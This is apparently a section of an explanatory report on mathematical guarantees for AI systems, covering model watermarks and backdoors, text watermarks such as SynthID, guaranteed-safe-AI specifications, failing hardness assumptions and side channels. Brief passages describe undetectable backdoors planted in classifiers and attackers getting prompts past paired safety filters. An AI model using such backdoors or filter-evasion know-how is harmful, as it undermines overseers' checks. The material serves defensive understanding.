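A watermark can also mark a model instead of its output. Suppose the hospital plants a backdoor in a classifier before publishing it, and keeps a secret list of scans that the classifier gets wrong. If the hospital later suspects that a company is selling a copy, it can test the company's product on those scans. A product that makes the same mistakes is probably a copy. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) requires that such scans look ordinary, that a company using the published classifier cannot avoid the mistakes within its computing budget, and that somebody who trains a model independently can answer correctly.

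They prove that at least one of three things exists for every classification task they consider:

- a watermark of this kind
- an *adversarial defence*, meaning an accurate classifier that either answers a batch of inputs with few errors or raises an alarm, and rarely raises one for ordinary inputs
- a *transferable attack*, which produces ordinary-looking inputs that fool every defender with comparable resources.

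Roughly, the argument starts with someone who tries to find ordinary-looking inputs that defeat a given classifier. If this is impossible for some classifier, that classifier is a defence. If it is possible, the inputs can serve as a watermark when a person who trains a new model could answer them correctly, and are a transferable attack otherwise.

The theorem does not establish which of the three exists for the hospital's task, and more than one may exist. As with Rejectron, a bounded VC dimension is enough for a defence. Some tasks with bounded VC dimension also have a watermark that is secure against fast adversaries. Głuch and colleagues constructed a task with a transferable attack using encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. They also proved that any task with such an attack must be computationally complex.

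As a rule of thumb, they suggest that a defender needs about T² operations against an attacker limited to T, if a defence exists at all. Taken literally, this is of little practical help. If an attacker used 10¹⁵ operations, about a second's work for a fast AI chip, the defender would need 10³⁰, which would take the same chip some 30 million years. The theorem also doesn't cover marks in generated text, so it neither supports nor contradicts the results about them.

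### Marks in use in 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required AI providers that serve its market to mark AI-generated content. Google has marked text from its Gemini models since 2024 with a method called SynthID, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. Anthropic announced in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that Claude would use a version of the same method. Its support page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, now lists 19 models with text watermarks. Google and OpenAI also use SynthID for images, according to Android Authority (2026).

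Like the scheme of Christ and colleagues, SynthID for text uses a key to replace the random numbers that determine the choice of words, but it computes the replacements from only the key and the few preceding words. The same few words often recur, and the numbers recur with them, so a user who collects enough output could in principle notice the pattern. According to Christ and Gunn, all schemes of this type face a trade-off. Using more of the preceding text makes repetitions rarer, but each edit then destroys more of the mark.

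The proofs of undetectability therefore do not cover the marks in Claude and Gemini. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Google DeepMind's 2024 paper on the method, describes one mode that preserves text quality and another that gives up some quality to make the mark easier to detect. BLOPIG's *Claude now watermarks its text* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed its settings. Anthropic bases its claim that readers cannot notice the mark on its own tests and on Google's, in which users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally.

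The false-alarm rate has a firmer mathematical basis. As BLOPIG explains, the detector computes several yes-or-no values for each token, and in human writing these behave like fair coin tosses. With 30 values for each of 200 tokens, the average of the 6,000 values has a 95 per cent chance of lying within about 0.013 of one half. The provider can choose how far above one half the average must be to raise an alarm. The calculation assumes that the values are independent, which is not true if a text keeps repeating the same phrases.

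A correct detection can still mislead people about who wrote a text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own drafts might get back text marked as AI output. Anthropic replied that light proofreading probably leaves too few of Claude's word choices for the watermark to be detected, but confirmed that translations carry it.

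None of the robustness theorems covers these text watermarks, but the impossibility theorem applies to them wherever its two assumptions hold. Anthropic expects the watermarks to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

For files such as images, Claude adds a digitally signed note to the metadata. The note is separate from the content, so it can easily get lost when people convert or share the file.

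Anthropic's watermark contains no information about the user. If the letters to the hospital's patients carried it, they could be traced to Claude but not to the person who requested them.

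## What a proof leaves out: specification, assumptions and implementation

A system can be unsafe even when the theorem about it is correct. The theorem may guarantee the wrong property, it may assume that a problem is hard when it is easy, or the program in use may differ from the one in the proof.

### Specifying harm

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to prove statements about an AI system's effects in the world as well as its answers. Their approach has three components:

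- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. In the protocols of earlier sections, by contrast, the verifier only checks what a prover supplies.

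Suppose the hospital wants software to control an insulin pump. The specification is that blood sugar must not fall below 4 millimoles per litre, and according to the world model, each unit of insulin lowers it by 1 to 3. The verifier can prove that two units are safe for a patient at 10, because the level will end up between 4 and 8. But if exercise has made this patient more sensitive to insulin, each unit might lower the level by 4. Two units would then bring it down to 2, which is dangerous. The proof would still be valid, but the world model it relies on would be wrong for this patient.

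Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to overestimate the range of possible effects where it cannot be exact. If the pump's model allowed for a fall of up to 4 per unit, the largest safe dose would be 1.5 units. If nobody could rule out a fall of 12 per unit, the largest safe dose would be half a unit, which might leave the patient at 9.5 and practically untreated. A cautious model keeps the proof valid, but it restricts the pump to smaller doses when people know less about the patient.

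Critics think that people usually know far too little about fields outside mathematics to prove things about them. Biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules for a program to reason with, and even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker says that one type of proposal would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and that about 40 per cent of human RNA is still unknown.

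Harm is also hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that never does anything that might plausibly harm a person. Proving this would require formal definitions of harm and causation, and they concede that neither is easy to formalise in general. A definition that counts every injury as harm would forbid surgery, and adding an exception for consent would require a definition of consent.

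They suggest defining harm separately for each setting, as the pump's specification does, or using several specifications at once. Where no proof is possible, they would accept an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm. They also argue that testing alone is worse. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A self-driving car's record over a million miles is good evidence only if other drivers keep behaving as they did during the test.

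The pump's proof also fails when patients change in a way that the model doesn't allow for. Its advantage is that the assumption is written down, so doctors can dispute it and a program can watch for violations. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a UK research programme on these ideas, proposes such monitoring. If blood sugar fell faster than the model allows, the monitor could stop the pump, but it could not remove insulin already given.

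Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. But engineers had good models of steel and stone, and critics doubt that anyone can build equally good models of people and societies.

Other supporters hope to prove more about what the AI itself computes. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a program that analyzed a neural network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm the network had learned. The researchers then used Dafny to prove that this code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example, and it works because addition has an exact definition. He would also make it illegal to release general AI without quantitative safety bounds, as it is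 illegal to sell drugs without them. Drug companies get their bounds from trials, so the comparison supports requiring quantitative bounds more than it supports requiring proofs.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, has run the Safeguarded AI programme since mid-2024, at first under Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its output.

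In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI models. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have selected none of the applicants, because he expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. His successor, Ammann, writes that ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027.

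ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. The systems range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

The programme has thus moved towards software and chips, which are easier to specify because people designed them to follow exact rules. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports such work, but not as a substitute for research on AI safety. One reason is that developers who offered only verified tools could not compete with those offering generally capable AI.

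### When a hardness assumption fails

If somebody finds a fast way to solve the problem used in a security reduction, the reduction remains valid but no longer shows that the system is secure. The system may still be secure, because a solution to the problem doesn't necessarily help an attacker.

Assumptions can also weaken gradually. Suppose the fastest way to solve a problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, and the reduction turns any attack on the system into a solution that takes 2³⁰ times as long. Breaking the system then takes at least 2⁹⁸ steps, which is infeasible. If a new algorithm solves the problem in 2⁹⁰ steps, the guarantee drops to 2⁶⁰ steps, which a fast AI chip can run in about 20 minutes.

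AI systems began to find such algorithms in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a better attack on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use.

A more serious disclosure followed on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rely on different mathematics. US security agencies had confirmed three days earlier that the discoveries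 affect some systems in current use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*.

The public therefore can't tell whether these weaknesses affect any of the theorems about machine learning. The exemption for the new standards is mildly reassuring about lattice problems, because several of those standards rely on lattices, but not about repeated squaring, which must be slow for the theorem about fast input filters to hold. A large quantum computer could split the puzzle's number into its two prime factors, and anyone who can do this can take the same shortcut as the puzzle's maker.

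Anthropic had published other AI-found results on 30 November, these about lattices. NIST's lattice standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes encryption faster. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group that reviews cryptographic incidents, explains that a new quantum algorithm solves some problems on large enough structured lattices much faster than expected. The number of steps grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured part.

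The standards use n = 256, for which this formula gives only 2⁶⁴ without its constants. But the constants are so large that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even against the weakest versions of the standards. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises users of the standards to change nothing for now, but wants cryptographers to reassess the strength of the keys.

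The backdoor in networks of cosines relies on lattices without this structure. Anthropic reported no better attack on those, and CIRG considers some of its other findings evidence that they are secure. If they are secure, the hospital is worse off, because the same hardness assumption makes the backdoor undetectable.

Proofs of impossibility also fail when an assumption they rely on is false. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reports that an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis was that, in the worst case, deciding whether a logical formula can be made true takes a number of steps exponential in the number of variables. Theorists had used it to prove that many other problems have no fast algorithm, and those proofs no longer apply.

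In practice, the problems are as hard as before. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

The table shows who would benefit if some of the assumptions behind earlier results turned out to be false.

| Assumption | What would lose its proof | Who would benefit |
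|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | Backdoors with a hidden signature check | Buyers with black-box access |
| One-way functions exist | Undetectable watermarks for text | Users who want to find the mark |
| Finding short vectors in lattices is hard | Backdoors in networks of cosines | Buyers who can see the weights |
| Repeated squaring cannot be sped up | The limit on fast input filters | Providers that filter prompts |
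| Nobody can find two sets of weights with the same commitment | Proofs that an answer came from a particular model | Contractors that secretly swap models |

The first two rows require only that some one-way function exists. If a particular function fails, a provider can replace it and the theorem still applies. CIRG recommends designing systems so that such replacements are quick, and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. For a watermark, the provider could compute each secret number from two pseudorandom functions with separate keys, add the results and keep only the part after the decimal point. The sum looks random as long as either function is secure. However, the provider can't withdraw text it has already marked with a function that later fails.

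Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that confidence in cryptography must come from withstanding rigorous scrutiny, and she welcomes AI as a new tool for that scrutiny. On this view, the evidence for a hardness assumption, like the evidence for a tested defence, is that attacks have failed. Hardness assumptions have much more of this evidence, because researchers have spent decades attacking the same few problems, while each new defence has only a short record.

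### Flaws in the program that runs

A real attacker may see more than the adversary model assumes. Suppose a program compares a guess with a secret 16-byte password one byte at a time and stops at the first difference. It takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first byte is right. An attacker with a precise clock can try all 256 values of the first byte, keep the slowest and go on to the next byte. This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 different guesses, instead of up to 256¹⁶. A leak through running time, power consumption or another physical effect is called a *side channel*.

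A proof that nobody can feasibly guess a 16-byte password assumes that the attacker learns only whether each guess was right. If the program stops comparing at the first wrong byte, its running time also reveals how many leading bytes were right. Programmers can fix this leak by always comparing all 16 bytes. They can also include the running time in what the attacker sees and prove that the time reveals nothing about the password, but that proof would not cover power consumption.

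The code may also differ from the mathematics. Many proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. If a prediction is close to the boundary between two answers, a verifier that ignores rounding may certify that the answer cannot change, even though it can when the network runs on the hospital's computer. Verifiers can allow for rounding errors, but their certificates then cover a slightly smaller range of inputs.

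Ammann adds that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it applies to the system they are using. The hospital might receive a valid proof for one version of the pump's software but install the next version. It can compare the installed file with the verified one, but it still relies on the processor to run the file as the proof assumes.

In HACMS, a US military research programme that Ammann cites, verified software nevertheless held up under testers' sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The verified components included seL4, the core of an operating system.

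### Guarantees that do not combine

Two uses of a secure system can be insecure together. If the hospital in the earlier encryption example uses the same stretched key for a second message, an eavesdropper can add the two encrypted messages bit by bit. The key cancels out, leaving the sum of the original messages. If that sum is all zeros, the eavesdropper learns that both patients have the same diagnosis. The proof is still correct, but it covers only one message per key.

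The changes a certificate covers can also get smaller when programs are connected. Suppose the hospital's classifier is certified for changes of less than 0.024 per pixel, but another program first sharpens the scan and can triple the differences between pixels. An attacker may then get outside the certified range by changing the original scan by only 0.008 per pixel.

Backup systems help less against attackers than against accidents. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that if two components fail independently, each at most once in n cases, they fail together at most once in n² cases. Two independent filters that each miss one attack in 1,000 would both miss one in a million. But an attacker who gets a prompt past one filter will try similar prompts on the other. If both filters learned from the same examples, the share of attacks that both miss may stay close to one in 1,000.

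The probability that at least one component fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, even if the failures are not independent. If a system has 1,000 components and each fails with probability at most 1 in 10,000, this bound is 10 per cent. For large systems the bound is often too high to be useful.

To combine proofs, designers can specify what each component requires of its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, then prove that each component's guarantees meet the requirements of the components that receive its outputs. The multi-agent version of CaMeL needed such requirements and guarantees between its agents, because labels disappeared there. Cryptographers use a stronger definition, *universal composability*, under which a protocol remains secure whatever else runs beside it. For many tasks, no protocol can meet this definition without a trusted set-up, such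 as a public random string that no party controls. Chip designers often combine methods, proving small units correct and testing the larger design with random inputs.

### Cheaper proofs and the wrong theorem

Proofs used to take too much work for most software. The proofs for seL4 took about 20 person-years and covered fewer than 10,000 lines of code. By 2026, AI systems could write machine-checked proofs of new research results, including the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. ARIA's eight projects will test how much this reduces the work for production software.

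AI also increases the amount of software that needs checking. Ammann mentions a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

A hospital does not have to trust an AI that writes proofs, because a small proof checker rejects any invalid step. But the checker can't determine whether the theorem is the one the hospital needs. Suppose the hospital asks for a program that never prescribes more than the maximum safe dose. A program that always prescribes nothing meets this specification. The hospital could rule that out by requiring the correct dose for the patient's weight, but the proof would then assume that the recorded weight is in kilograms. If a nurse enters "154" for a patient who weighs 154 pounds (70 kilograms), the verified program prescribes 2.2 times the right dose.

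The same problem arises in research. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that if an attack recovers keys within hours, anyone can run it to check that it works. For a subtler speed-up, a Lean proof can help, but it depends heavily on how the theorem is formulated, which human experts often have to check. Szeider checked the formulation for the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that the Lean theorem correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound.

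As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions. Her programme therefore funds tools that help people examine these by showing them unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For the dose program, such a tool might show the hospital's doctors that prescribing nothing would satisfy their first specification, and prompt them to state which unit the weights are in.
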